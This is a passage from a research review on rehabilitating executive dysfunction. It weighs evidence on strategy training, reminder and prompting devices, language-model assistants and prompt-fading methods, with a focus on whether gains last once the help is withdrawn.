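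The benefits may also be smaller than the table suggests. Six of the 19 groups had no comparison group, so their figures include any practice effect. In twelve groups, the therapists had modified the training or added something to it, such as problem-solving therapy. *Goal Management Training for rehabilitation of executive functions*, an earlier review of twelve studies in brain injury, found that such combinations worked better than the training alone. Levine also helped develop the programme, and Baycrest, the Toronto centre where he works, sells it.

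The longest follow-up of adults is less encouraging. Tornås, Løvstad and colleagues (2016), in *Rehabilitation of Executive Functions in Patients with Chronic Acquired Brain Injury*, combined the routine with text alerts and lessons in regulating emotions, and compared the combination with an educational workshop. According to *Use It or Lose It?* (2019), those who had learned the routine reported better executive function and quality of life six months after the course. Five years later, 50 of the study's 67 participants answered the questionnaires again, and the improvements were no longer significant.

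People plausibly lost the benefit because they stopped using the routine, as the title implies, but the questionnaires covered executive function and quality of life, so they could not distinguish people who had dropped the routine from people who still used it and no longer benefited. Sixteen people with brain injuries who took a related course did say that they kept using its strategies after the training ended, for instance when studying for exams. According to *Long-Term Use and Perceived Benefits of Goal-Oriented Attentional Self-Regulation Training*, they had kept their gains when the researchers tested them ten weeks later.

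If disuse is the cause, an occasional refresher should help. A trial at St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, listed on the clinical trial finder TrialX, is designed to test this with a booster session and a longer period of smartphone cues. It follows participants for a year.

### Learning to think of options

Goal Management Training mostly teaches people to keep to a goal and order the steps, so it does little for a person who can think of only one way to solve a problem. Other programmes teach people to come up with several options before choosing one, usually by brainstorming. One programme taught patients to ask "what if?" about likely obstacles. The woman with the tablets would ask what she could do if the surgery's phone line were busy.

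Waterson reviewed seven randomised trials of such programmes, with 364 adults in total. Most had mild or moderate traumatic injuries, and all had been injured at least six months earlier. The trials averaged 5 out of 10 for quality. Each compared the programme with some other help, ranging from an information booklet to computer drills.

Spikman and colleagues ran the best-designed trial, with 75 patients. Those who learned strategies did no better than a computer-drill group on the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. But six months later, they did better by about half a standard deviation on a simulated secretarial job. In a trial of 30 people by Miotto and colleagues, the trained group improved more on a test of running errands, but not on a card-sorting test. That advantage was no longer significant after six months.

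Waterson concludes that the programmes may offer modest benefits, especially on lifelike tasks, but that the results are inconsistent and often don't last. The evidence is most limited for generating solutions, the skill that sets these programmes apart. Only one trial, with 33 people, scored this skill separately, and its two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

Clinical guidelines are more positive. Waterson notes that they recommend strategy training as a core treatment for executive dysfunction, citing a 2023 guideline by Jeffay and colleagues from the international INCOG series. A 2013 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found only limited evidence that rehabilitation improves executive function. An earlier review by Kennedy and colleagues helps explain the difference. Patients given strategy training often improved a lot, but no more than those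 given other treatments, and the gains carried over poorly to real life. Clinicians have to offer patients some treatment, so a guideline can reasonably recommend the best-supported one even when the evidence that it beats the alternatives is weak.

### Why the measures disagree

In the psychosis trial, only the participants' own reports showed a benefit from the training. In Stamenova and Levine's analysis, patients' reports showed the smallest benefit of the five types of measure. In the children's trial, the laboratory tests and the kitchen task gave opposite results. Small samples explain some of these differences, but the measures also capture different things.

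Laboratory tests are more structured than daily life, so people who mainly have trouble getting started may do well on them. Before training, the participants in the psychosis trial scored about as well as healthy people on a tower-building puzzle, so they had little room to improve on it.

A questionnaire covers weeks of ordinary life, including the tasks that a person never began. But answers depend on mood, and the trained group in the psychosis trial had become less anxious and depressed than the waiting-list group. A person who has just learned to notice slips may also report more of them while making fewer. Brandt and colleagues think something similar may have happened to the parents, who learned about executive problems alongside their children and may have underestimated those problems at the start. People who cope better may also take on harder tasks and run into new difficulties,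 which can hide their improvement.

Watching someone cook a meal or run errands is the closest test of what the training is meant to improve, because the person has to decide what to do first and notice when something has gone wrong. But one meal is a small sample of behaviour, and the result depends on how familiar the kitchen and recipe are. Waterson adds that lifelike tests may resemble the examples therapists use in the course. A good score may then show only that the person has learned that kind of task, rather than how to plan better in general.

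### Better ability, a learned routine or better insight

The claim that rehabilitation "rebuilds" planning could mean that the impaired ability has improved, that the person has learned a routine to work around the impairment, or that the person now knows where they tend to go wrong. All three can make daily life easier, but they have different consequences for fading assistance.

If the ability itself had recovered, people should do better on unfamiliar tasks without having to think about the routine. The evidence for this is weak. The strongest is the children's improvement in holding back wrong responses, but a child who has spent weeks learning to stop and think would probably make fewer hasty errors on such a test even if the underlying ability were unchanged. Stamenova and Levine expected trained people to respond more slowly on some tests because they would be monitoring themselves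 more, as one would expect of people applying a routine.

A learned routine fits most of the results better. It would explain why G.O. could plan tasks he had not practised, and why gains might fade in people who stopped using it. Haugen and colleagues also think the training mainly helped their participants to compensate, though they suggest the routine could improve the underlying functions if it became automatic with repetition. After a stroke, people may be able to apply a strategy beyond the activities they practise in therapy. In *Combined Cognitive-Strategy and Task-Specific Training Improve Transfer to Untrained Activities*, McEwen, Polatajko and colleagues compared this training with usual outpatient care in people less than three months after a stroke. The strategy group showed more transfer, but the trial was exploratory.

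Better insight could explain why the educational workshops did so well. The children and their families learned how a brain injury affects attention, memory and planning, although the children did not learn the stopping routine. A family that understands the problem can put a checklist on the fridge or leave more time before school, so that fewer things go wrong even if the child's ability to plan has not improved.

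A person may also need insight to benefit from a routine at all, since they have to notice a lapse before they can say "stop". Skidmore, Dawson and colleagues randomly assigned thirty people who had recently had a stroke to strategy training or to sessions with a therapist who listened and reflected back what they said, and judged the training promising (*Strategy Training Shows Promise for Addressing Disability in the First 6 Months*). In a later analysis of thirty stroke patients, Skidmore, Swafford and colleagues examined whether people with poor awareness gained less from the training, which they considered a real possibility (*Self-awareness and recovery of independence with strategy training*).

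The most realistic aim for an assistant that is meant to fade is to teach a routine, which the person has to practise. The assistant could give someone like G.O. an empty sheet to fill in, rather than writing the plan for him, and then keep the list for him while he cooks. If he stopped using the routine a year later, the assistant might have to bring the sheet back for a while.

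## What remains when a prompting device is taken away?

Pagers, text messages and spoken instructions help many people with executive dysfunction do things they would otherwise miss. Far fewer studies have looked at what happens after the device is removed. In the largest of these studies, most of the people who had benefited from a pager were still doing better seven weeks after giving it back. Others returned to where they had started, and people with poorer executive function kept less of the benefit. Language-model assistants are much newer, and researchers have tried them with only a few people who have trouble planning.

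### What each device leaves to the person

Gillespie, Best and O'Neill (2012), in *Cognitive Function and Assistive Technology for Cognition*, sort devices by the mental work they support. Three of their five classes help people carry out plans. A reminder names a task when it is time to do it. An alert draws the person's attention back to a goal. A content-free alert, such as a text that says only "STOP", does this without mentioning the goal. Micro-prompting takes the person through a task one step at a time. The table shows what each would leave to the woman who has to book a blood pressure check before her tablets run out.

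| Device | What she receives | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reminder | "Phone the surgery", at ten in the morning | Start the call, check her rota first, and find another way if the line is busy |
| Content-free alert | "STOP", at an unpredictable moment | Recall that she meant to book, choose the next step and start it |
| Step-by-step instruction | "Check your rota", then "Open the website" once she has confirmed the first step | Carry out each step, confirm it, and notice if an instruction doesn't fit her situation |

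Someone also has to set up the device. Phone calendar users do this themselves, which is a planning task because they must decide in advance what needs doing and when. With NeuroPage, the reminder service for people with brain injury, office staff entered the schedule and sent the messages, so the user only had to wear the pager and read it.

So far, the trials don't support the idea that the content-free alert is the most likely of the three to have benefits that last after it stops. The idea may seem plausible because the alert has the lowest prompt level, since the person does most of the thinking.

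### Seven weeks with a pager, seven weeks without

*Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2001) followed a successful pilot and tested NeuroPage with 143 people aged 8 to 83. Most had had a traumatic head injury or a stroke, and all had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation. For two weeks, the researchers monitored how well each person managed everyday activities such as washing, taking medicine and keeping appointments. One group then had a pager for seven weeks and gave it back, while the other waited seven weeks before getting one.

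More than 80 per cent of the people who completed the trial did significantly better with the pager than in the first two weeks. Seven weeks after returning it, most of them were still doing significantly better than at the start.

The follow-up result comes only from the first group, because the trial ended after sixteen weeks, when the second group had just finished its seven weeks with the pager. Everyone in the second group had a pager during the first group's follow-up, so there was no comparison group that went without one for the whole trial. Some of the lasting improvement could be natural recovery, and some could come from relatives. A husband who has seen a nine o'clock reminder work for seven weeks may start giving it himself, and his wife's results would then look just as good without the pager.

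Fish, Manly and colleagues (2008), in *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning*, further analysed the trial's data to compare 36 people who had had a stroke with people who had traumatic injuries. The pager helped both groups. After it was taken away, the people with traumatic injuries kept the benefit on average, while the stroke patients returned to their starting level.

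The stroke patients were older, their injuries were more recent, and their executive function was poorer. Executive function looks like the most important of these differences, because it also mattered among the people with traumatic injuries. Those with poorer executive function kept less of the benefit, even after adjusting for the demographic differences. Fish and colleagues suggest that executive dysfunction may prevent a temporary reminder from becoming a self-sustaining routine.

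Researchers can't randomly assign people to have good or poor executive function, so the link with executive function remains a correlation. It still means that we can learn little from a person's response to a device about whether they could do without it. The stroke patients, for example, responded well to the pager but lost all their gains after it was taken away.

### A patient who went back to the pager

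The case of R.P. shows how long this need can last. *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient* (Fish, Manly and Wilson, 2008) describes a woman whose brain haemorrhage at 42 damaged both frontal lobes. Her memory and general intelligence were average. She knew which tasks she had to do and wanted to do them, but could not act on that intention.

R.P. used NeuroPage for about five years to remind her to take her medication, wash clothes, water the plants and go to a voluntary placement. She and her husband then replaced it with an electronic organiser that she programmed herself, hoping it would make her more independent. This was an informal kind of fading, since she still received reminders but took over setting them. She could program the organiser and found it somewhat useful, but she used it less and less and finally stopped.

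When the researchers saw R.P. again, more than ten years after the first study, she was missing her medication and took about five hours to get ready in the morning. Her scores on cognitive tests had barely changed over the decade, so cognitive decline is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that setting the reminders herself had become too burdensome. Her husband thought the pager had worked better because its messages seemed to her to come from somebody else. It is hard to predict whether a message from an AI assistant would feel to her like a request from someone else or like an alarm she had set herself.

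The researchers then brought back her old aids one at a time, with periods in between when she had neither. The first was a paper checklist of the stages in her morning and evening routines, and its effect was unclear. The second was the pager, which sent her fourteen messages a day for seventeen days. With it, R.P. got ready much faster in the morning and the evening and took her medication far more reliably. When the researchers took the pager away for a week, her performance immediately fell back to its earlier level.

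A message such as "Bath time" was enough to start R.P. on several related tasks that she could do without further help. She needed little prompting, but she needed it every day, and she formed no habit that could replace it in either the five years or the seventeen days. R.P. is one patient, and her husband, who kept the records, knew which aid she was using. Still, it is hard to explain an immediate fall on all three measures by his expectations alone.

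### Texts that say only "STOP"

Goal Management Training works only if people remember to stop, and content-free alerts are meant to remind them. *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM) for the rehabilitation*, by Gracey, Fish and colleagues, built on an earlier experiment in which people with brain injuries had to phone an answering machine at set times of day. They had learned to link the word "STOP" with pausing to review their intentions, and received it by text on randomly chosen days. On those days they made more of the calls, and closer to the right time. If the texts had taught them to pause unprompted, they should have done about as well on the other days.

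The larger trial tested whether such texts also help people with their own tasks. It included 74 adults who had been injured at least a year earlier. Half had two training sessions, each of up to two hours, on a shortened version of Goal Management Training. They then received eight "STOP" texts at random times each working day. The other half learned about brain injury, played Tetris, and received eight texts a day asking them to ignore the message. After three weeks, the second group had the training and the "STOP" texts, and the first group received no more texts.

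Participants reported how many of their intended tasks they had completed each day, and an answering machine recorded the calls they had agreed to make. Among the 59 people who finished, the share of intentions achieved was 3.7 percentage points higher with the training and texts than without them (confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4). For the phone calls alone, the benefit was 7 points. Gracey and colleagues also compared everyone in the two groups as originally assigned at the end of the first three weeks. That difference was 1 point and could easily have been chance, but the comparison included too few people to detect anything but a large effect.

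The first group had already had the training when its texts stopped, so any lasting effect should have shown up in the next three weeks. Gracey and colleagues conclude that the training made a detectable difference only while the texts were arriving. They add that participants may also have forgotten some of the training by then. Scores on tests of executive function did not change at any point, which is more consistent with compensating for the impairment than with restoring function.

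In the results for the phone calls, the effect of the texts again seemed to differ by type of injury. People with traumatic injuries did better with the texts, as the researchers had hoped. The stroke patients seemed to lose more when the texts stopped than they had gained from them. But this time their executive function was not significantly poorer than the others', so poor executive function explains the pager trial's results better than these. The pattern could also be due to chance, since there were only 21 stroke patients.

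### Spoken steps in the morning

Step-by-step instruction does the most for the person, and it suits people who would get lost in the middle of a task even if somebody started them off. Waterson describes one such voice system, GUIDE, which asks whether the user has finished one part of a task before it gives the next prompt.

O'Neill, Best and colleagues (2017) tested a micro-prompting device with 24 patients in a rehabilitation hospital who needed prompting to wash and dress (*Efficacy of a micro-prompting technology in reducing support needed by people*). They counted the spoken prompts that trained staff had to give during the morning routine. Patients needed significantly less support when they used the device than during usual rehabilitation.

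This is a real gain for a hospital with too few staff, or for a wife who has to talk her husband through every shower. It is weak evidence of learning, though, because the device was giving prompts in place of the staff. A patient who hears twenty instructions from a machine instead of a nurse needs as much prompting as before. The trial ended with a period without the device, but the reduction O'Neill and colleagues report is for the time when patients were using it. The trial would show that patients had learned the routine only if staff prompts stayed low after the device was removed.

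### Why some people keep the gains

Habit may explain why some people kept doing their tasks without a pager. Fish, Wilson and Manly (2010), in *The assessment and rehabilitation of prospective memory problems in people*, distinguish tasks triggered by the clock, by an event, such as seeing a postbox, and by the person's own previous action, as when someone takes medicine after breakfast. In one study they describe, participants had to make a phone call once a day for five days, and the most successful strategy was to tie the call to something they already did routinely.

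A timed reminder can help create such a tie. If a pager reminds the woman to take her tablet at eight every morning, she will usually be at breakfast when it goes off, and after seven weeks breakfast itself may be enough to remind her. But she has to book the blood pressure check only a few times a year, and never in quite the same circumstances, so no habit can form around it. The people in the NeuroPage trial had both kinds of task, so some may have kept up their medication but gone back to missing appointments, and still have done better overall than at the start.

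This could also explain why the "STOP" texts had so little lasting effect. They came at random times, so users could not learn to associate them with any part of the day. Users also received them for three weeks, compared with seven for the pager. If regularity matters this much, a specific reminder at a fixed time may be easier to withdraw than a bare alert at random times, even though it does more of the task for the person. No trial has compared the two directly.

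Habit doesn't explain R.P., who had years of regular reminders. The reason may be the kind of impairment she had. Fish and colleagues distinguish people who forget what they intended to do from people who remember but still don't act. A forgetful person who is reminded at the same time every day can learn that nine o'clock is the time for tablets. R.P. already knew that. She needed a prompt to start, and being prompted one day didn't help her start on her own the next. G.P., the young man who acted only when the examiner asked whether he had something to do, may have the same problem.

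Natural recovery is a weaker explanation. The stroke patients in the NeuroPage trial had more recent injuries, so recovery should have helped them more, yet they were the ones who lost their gains. Recovery may have helped some people manage without the pager, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the groups.

Practice may matter as well. After a stroke, some people ignore one side of their body and stop using that arm or leg. Gillespie and colleagues describe an alarm that sounds when the user hasn't moved the neglected limb for a while. In a randomised trial with 36 people, those who had used the alarm moved better two years after the treatment. The alarm could not move the limb for them, so they practised each time it went off. Moving an arm is much simpler than planning a week, but the result shows that a prompt can have effects long after it is taken away.

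### Why the reviews disagree

The published results for these devices are almost all positive. Gillespie and colleagues found 91 studies, of which 61 reported a benefit, four had mixed results and 26 did not test for an effect. None reported that a device had failed outright, which suggests that failures went unpublished. The studies were also very small, averaging between eight and nine participants. A third followed a single person, and only three were randomised controlled trials. Waterson cites a later meta-analysis that found a very large benefit, 1.27 standard deviations, in people with memory impairments.

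*A systematic review of personal smart technologies used to improve outcomes* (Kettlewell, das Nair and Radford, 2019) used stricter criteria and reached a different conclusion. It included only randomised trials in adults with brain injuries, and found six, with 244 participants in total. The trials covered NeuroPage, text messages, a smartphone app, an iPad and a personal digital assistant. Pooling four of the trials showed no significant effect on whether people achieved their goals, or on cognitive or psychological function. However, in one trial with 42 people, participants met more of their memory-related goals.

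These findings can be reconciled, partly because four modest trials of different devices can miss a real effect. Kettlewell and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that the devices don't work. The choice of outcome also matters. A pager message about tablets most directly affects whether the person takes them, which is close to what the NeuroPage trial measured. There is less reason to expect it to improve mood or scores on a memory test. The devices probably help people with the tasks they prompt, but the case for any wider benefit is weak.

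None of the six trials measured independence, although it is the usual reason for giving someone a device. The trials therefore could not have shown whether people who achieved more of their goals with a device also became less able to manage without it.

### Assistants built on language models

A language-model assistant can supply all three kinds of help. It can send a reminder, ask the user to stop and think, or work out the steps of a task that is new to it. A pager sends only messages somebody has written, and GUIDE follows routines prepared in advance.

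Waterson tested Smart Steps AI, the app that speaks its answers one step at a time, with 23 adults who had moderate or severe brain injuries. Most were inpatients in rehabilitation. Waterson asked each participant to solve five everyday problems alone and five with the app, in an order that varied from person to person. With the app, they listened to its answer and then described a solution in their own words. Two assessors, who didn't know which solutions were given with the app's help, counted the relevant steps and rated each solution's effectiveness from 1 to 7. The app could not reliably understand three participants, which left 20 for the analysis.

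Solutions contained an average of 3.02 relevant steps with the app and 2.72 without it (p = 0.057, from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement). The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference could well be due to chance. Solutions were rated no more effective with the app (median 3.3) than without it (median 3.7), and that difference is too small to mean anything.

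This is surprising, because the participants had heard a complete answer just before they gave their own. Waterson suggests that the answers were too long for people with memory problems to retain, and that some participants may have found it artificial to repeat what the app had just told them. The test also didn't match the app's intended use. Someone using it to cook would hear one step, do it, and ask for the next, without having to remember the whole plan. The experiment therefore shows little about how well the app helps people carry out a task.

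It does suggest that hearing a plan is a poor way to learn to make one. Waterson had expected better results because of an earlier experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, which used a similar planning test and the same two measures. After brief training in drawing on memories of similar events, people with traumatic brain injuries made more effective plans with more relevant steps.

About two-thirds of the participants thought the app had improved their problem-solving, but the assessors' ratings did not support this. Politeness may have influenced their answers, since some of them already knew Brian O'Neill, who led the GUIDE trial, co-created Smart Steps AI and supervised the study at the clinical sites.

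The researcher had to step in an average of 4.33 times per problem during two practice problems, but only 1.71 times per problem during the five that counted. The most common intervention was telling participants to say "next" to make the app continue, and the researcher also had to restart the app frequently. The participants were learning to operate the app, but these figures don't show that they were learning to plan.

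The varied order of the two conditions gives a rough check on whether using the app changed how participants later planned without it. Some participants solved problems alone after using the app, and others before trying it. If the app had taught them to plan, or had made them lazier, the gap between aided and unaided performance should have differed between the two groups. The order made no detectable difference, but with 20 people and a single session, only a large effect would have been visible.

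The app also had faults that matter more for this group than for most users. It sometimes kept producing steps indefinitely, and the steps became less and less appropriate. During preparations for the study, it responded to a question about a broken microwave by telling the user to take the microwave apart. A person who has trouble monitoring their own actions is less likely than others to notice that such an instruction is dangerous.

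An earlier study, *An exploration of the use of artificial intelligence to supplement activity performance* (McDonagh, O'Neill and Hynes, 2025), did take the app away. It followed one woman with frontal lobe damage before, during and after she used the app. The researchers scored how well she ordered the steps of cooking a meal and clearing up. Her scores rose from each period to the next, which they attributed to learning. The app had limited therapeutic impact. According to Waterson, it also left out safety and hygiene steps and frustrated her by misunderstanding her speech.

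This design works well when an aid has no lasting effect, as with R.P., whose performance fell as soon as the pager was removed. But when the person may be learning, the results are hard to interpret. If the woman was still doing well without the app, the app might have taught her the order of the steps, or she might only have improved with practice.

Another app, ProSolv, leaves more of the thinking to its users. It reminds them of the steps of effective problem-solving and stores lists of solutions that suit them. Waterson reports that users improved in a feasibility study and in a single case, but the main group comparison showed no significant benefit, probably because of weaknesses in its methods.

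Outside brain injury, the most developed example is a desktop assistant for software engineers with ADHD, described in *Tether* (Shah, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2025). The program records which window is open and how long the computer has been idle, and sends an encouraging notification when the user seems to have lost focus. The user can also ask its chatbot for help with a task that feels overwhelming. The developers tried the program only on themselves, in scenarios they had written in advance.

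*Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) added a planning mode that asks about the project and then writes a checklist of small tasks. A debugging mode can either ask guiding questions or give the solution. Sixteen people with expertise in ADHD or computing, two of whom said they had ADHD, watched a video of the new version and rated it out of 5. They gave it 4.00 for breaking large tasks into steps and 3.81 for helping people start, but only 3.31 for helping them finish. They thought it about as likely to become a distraction as to be adopted. One feared that junior programmers "may develop a dependency on the tool" and lose the motivation to solve problems themselves.

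One software engineer with ADHD used the program at work for about two weeks. He found the planning mode most valuable because he struggled to break his work into smaller pieces, and he reported that the notifications helped him refocus when his attention drifted. Shah and colleagues did not measure how much work he finished, either with the program or after he stopped using it. Because the planning mode did what he found hardest, his satisfaction does not show whether he was getting better at doing it himself.

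None of these studies reduced an assistant's help in stages, and no published trial appears to have done so in people with executive dysfunction. The pager trials could only compare having the device with not having it. An assistant could move gradually from a full checklist to a single next step, and then to a message containing only "STOP".

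## How can prompts be withdrawn without losing the skill?

Behaviour analysts, who study how surroundings and rewards shape what people do, have detailed rules for reducing prompts step by step. The rules cover how much help to give first, when to give less and what to do after a mistake. Teachers use them mainly with children who have autism or learning disabilities. Therapists who treat memory loss have developed similar methods for adults. With both methods, people can keep a skill after the prompts stop, but most of the evidence comes from simple skills with a single right answer.

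### Moving control to the natural cue

If a person acts when prompted and never otherwise, the prompt controls the action. Fading is meant to move that control to the natural cue, whatever should set off the action when nobody is helping. Suppose a teacher holds up a flag, asks "What's this?" and immediately says the country's name. A child who repeats the name is responding to the teacher's voice. Fading has worked when the child names the country on seeing the flag. For an adult who has to plan a weekly shop, the natural cue might be an almost empty fridge.

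Sometimes control stays with the prompt, and a person who has learned a skill consistently fails to use it until prompted. Behaviour analysts call this prompt dependence. Gorgan (2017), in *An Assessment of Treatment Options for Pre-existing Prompt Dependence in Children*, gives the example of a child who asks for milk only after an adult says "What do you want?" The adult hasn't mentioned milk, so the child must already know how to ask for it.

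### The schedules

Most-to-least prompting starts with enough help to make success almost certain. In *Other Prompting Procedures*, Chazin and Ledford (2016) describe teaching a child to go to the sink after using the toilet. The teacher first steers the child there by hand. Once the child goes reliably, the teacher only points, and later gives no help. If the child then fails to go, the teacher returns to pointing for several more attempts before trying again without help. Chazin and Ledford criticize the method for having no clear guidelines on when to reduce the help, so a child may be able to manage alone for days or weeks before the teacher allows it.

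Least-to-most prompting starts every attempt with no help and adds it as needed. Gorgan presented a task and waited five seconds. If the child did nothing or made a mistake, she gave a spoken instruction such as "Get a fork" and waited another five seconds. Next she pointed, and finally she demonstrated. This schedule needs no rule for when to reduce help, because a child who is learning will succeed earlier in the sequence and so receive less of it. However, the child may make several mistakes before reaching the right answer.

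Graduated guidance is for teaching physical actions such as brushing teeth. The teacher guides the learner's hand, loosening or tightening the hold from moment to moment depending on how well the learner moves. As the learner takes over, the teacher's hand moves back to the wrist and then the elbow, and finally follows the movement without touching. The teacher judges how much help to give by feel rather than by counting successes, so the method would be hard to turn into rules for an assistant that only talks.

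Time delay keeps the prompt the same but makes it come later. In the first session, the teacher gives the prompt immediately. With constant time delay, the teacher then waits a fixed time before each prompt, such as five seconds. With progressive time delay, the wait starts at one second and grows. Either way, the learner can answer first and still gets the prompt if they don't.

*A Comparison of Variations of Prompt Delay During Instruction* (O'Neill, McDowell and Leslie, 2020) gives exact rules for changing the delay before a prompt. (Sean O'Neill is not the Brian O'Neill who tested spoken prompts in hospital.) Each session had nine attempts. After eight or nine correct answers, with or without a prompt, the learner moved to the next delay. After two errors in a row, or three in total, the learner returned to the previous delay. To show mastery, learners had to get at least eight answers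 right in each of three consecutive sessions, one of them without prompts.

### The best schedule differs between learners

Sean O'Neill and colleagues taught the names of flags to four pupils aged 11 to 18 who had autism and severe learning difficulties. They compared progressive delay with constant delays of two and five seconds. All three procedures worked, although one pupil needed an easier version of the task. Progressive delay generally led to fewer errors, probably because the short early waits left little time to make one. O'Neill and colleagues also describe an earlier study of three learners, in which Ault and colleagues found a constant delay slightly more efficient.

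Libby and colleagues compared prompting schedules with three learners. Plain most-to-least prompting was the slowest. Adding a short delay made it nearly as fast as least-to-most prompting, and learners made fewer errors.

No single schedule for withdrawing prompts works best for everyone. *A systematic evaluation of prompt fading methods during conditional discrimination training* (2020) compared three schedules in three boys with autism. One boy mastered the task with progressive time delay and another with least-to-most prompting, while the third didn't master it with any schedule. When the two successful boys later had a choice, each preferred the schedule that had worked for him. Gorgan describes a larger study by Seaver and Bourret, in which ten learners built structures out of blocks and the most efficient schedule again differed between learners. Some of these differences could be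 chance, since each learner tried each schedule on only a few items. Even so, the results make it hard to justify choosing one schedule in advance for every user of an assistant.

Starting with a poor prompting method may also do lasting harm. Sean O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment by Cengher and colleagues with four learners, in which most-to-least prompting worked best and least-to-most was the least efficient. The researchers then used most-to-least prompting to teach the remaining material. Three of the four learners mastered material they had not been helped with before, but none mastered the material they had first met under least-to-most prompting, possibly because their earlier mistakes got in the way.

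### People who wait for the prompt

Gorgan tested ways to treat prompt dependence once it has developed. Her four participants, aged 4 to 16, did the chosen tasks correctly at least 80 per cent of the time after a prompt, but no more than 20 per cent of the time without one. She tried three treatments with each person, each on a different household task or a different set of phrases describing plastic animals.

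In the first treatment, participants earned a treat or token for acting unprompted but only praise for acting after a prompt. The second was prompt fading, in which a spoken model such as "frog jumping" was shortened to "frog ju" and then to "fr". In the third, Gorgan gave participants ten seconds to answer instead of five, offered no prompts, and rewarded correct answers.

Ralph, aged 16, needed constant prompting to do his laundry and make meals. With the longer wait and no prompts, he mastered drying his clothes in four sessions. Prompt fading also worked, but he took eight sessions to master washing them. Rewarding him for acting unprompted did not get him to make a microwave meal by himself. When Gorgan switched that task to the longer wait, Ralph mastered it in two sessions, apparently because he already knew what to do and had been waiting to be told.

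Benny, aged 14, rarely answered during the longer wait and did best when only unprompted answers earned him a treat. Mario, aged five, did equally well with the longer wait and with fading. Finn, aged four, mastered everything, including a set of phrases that Gorgan had left untreated for comparison, so his results can't show which treatment worked.

People may learn to wait for prompts because they are rewarded for it. Gorgan quotes McClannahan and Krantz, who wrote that during prompted teaching "passive waiting is one of the responses that is repeatedly rewarded". In an experiment by Cividini-Motta and Ahearn, all four autistic learners acquired the skill when unprompted answers earned a greater reward than prompted ones, but none did when both earned the same reward. An assistant that gives users the same finished plan whether they try or wait would repeat the unsuccessful condition, and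 waiting takes less effort.

But people can also wait for prompts because their impairment stops them from starting. R.P., the woman who relied on a pager for years, would have looked much like Ralph on Gorgan's test. Both knew their tasks and did them when prompted, but often didn't do them otherwise. When the prompts stopped, Ralph began to act by himself, while R.P. immediately went back to missing her medication. Trying a task without prompts can help distinguish these cases, if missing the task would do little harm.

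### Why errors can stick

Vanishing cues, a method from memory rehabilitation, resembles most-to-least prompting. Gopi and colleagues describe how Glisky and colleagues used it to teach computer terms. The learner first saw a definition with the whole word. Each later attempt showed one letter fewer than the learner had needed the time before. After a wrong answer, letters were added back until the learner could say the word.

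Over eight weeks, people with memory impairments learned more words this way than by guessing and then seeing the answer. Hunkin and Parkin later found no such advantage. In Glisky's experiment, the learning also depended on the exact wording of the definitions. When the researchers rephrased them, people with memory impairments needed letter cues more often than healthy people did.

Errorless learning tries to prevent wrong guesses. The therapist immediately says that the word beginning with "BR" is "BREAD", rather than asking the person to guess it. Baddeley and Wilson compared this with guessing in people with severe memory impairments and in healthy younger and older adults. All three groups learned more when they didn't guess, but the difference was largest for people with memory impairments.

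The usual explanation is that people have two kinds of memory. Conscious memory lets someone recall that they guessed "BRING" and that the therapist corrected them. Unconscious memory makes anything a person has just said or done a little easier to repeat. If only unconscious memory still works well, the person forgets the correction but becomes more likely to say "BRING" again. Some researchers reject this explanation and think errorless learning draws on whatever conscious memory remains.

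People with executive dysfunction may repeat errors even if their memory is good. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* (Bertens, Fasotti and colleagues, 2013) suggests that they may not notice an error, or may be unable to change what they do when someone points it out. A man who keeps going to the shop without looking in his cupboards may be practising that error.

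A related method, spaced retrieval, helps people retain what they have learned. The therapist asks for the same information after longer and longer gaps. If the person makes a mistake, the therapist gives the answer and goes back to the previous gap. An assistant could use this schedule to check a skill weeks after it stopped prompting. However, most studies of the method have used material with little connection to daily life, such as names and faces.

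### Two trials after brain injury

The methods have also helped adults with brain injuries learn more complicated tasks. In *Systematic instruction for individuals with acquired brain injury*, Powell, Glang and colleagues (2012) gave 29 people with moderate to severe cognitive impairments twelve 45-minute lessons each in using a Palm personal digital assistant, a handheld forerunner of the smartphone. The participants had been injured an average of more than thirteen years earlier, so natural recovery is unlikely to explain what they learned.

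Of the 29 people, 15 were randomly assigned to systematic instruction. The trainer demonstrated each step before the learner tried it, corrected mistakes at once, and carefully reduced her help. She began nearly every lesson with a check of earlier skills and added new steps only when the learner had mastered or nearly mastered the earlier ones. Mastery meant a perfect score on two checks in a row. She also covered unneeded buttons with stickers. The other 14 people learned by exploring the device, and she corrected their mistakes only after they had tried to fix them.

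Straight after the lessons, the two groups did not differ significantly. After thirty days in which nobody had the device, the systematic group did better by 1.44 standard deviations. They took 41 seconds for each task they got right, compared with 58 in the other group. A test on the last day of teaching would not have shown most of this advantage. However, the systematic group did no better on a program that neither group had practised.

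The trial can't show how much of the advantage came from fading. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a package that also included demonstrations and spaced practice. The exploring group spent only 15 to 20 minutes of each lesson on the calendar, the main subject of the test, so they probably practised it less. The lead researcher also taught both groups, which could have favoured the method she had developed.

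Bertens and colleagues combined errorless learning with Goal Management Training, the stop-and-plan routine that G.O. learned for cooking. Each patient chose two everyday tasks, such as preparing a meal or sorting the post, and had eight one-hour sessions. In the errorless version, therapists used cue cards, instructions and demonstrations to prevent mistakes, and faded these cues once the patient carried out the steps without error or hesitation. In the usual version, patients worked out the steps themselves, and therapists commented only after a mistake.

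*Do Old Errors Always Lead to New Truths?* (2015) reports results for 67 patients with executive dysfunction. Those who had the errorless version of the training improved more on their chosen tasks, by 15 points on a percentage scale (confidence interval 5 to 26), or 0.74 standard deviations. The assessors didn't know which training each patient had received. Therapists also rated the patients in the errorless group as closer to their goals, but the patients' own ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

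This is the most relevant trial for an assistant that supports planning, and its results favour giving plenty of help at first. But the patients were tested soon after training, on the tasks they had practised. Therapists also helped the errorless group define the steps, while the other group had to define them alone. The trial therefore shows that patients carried out a well-supported plan better, but it doesn't show that they became better at making new plans.

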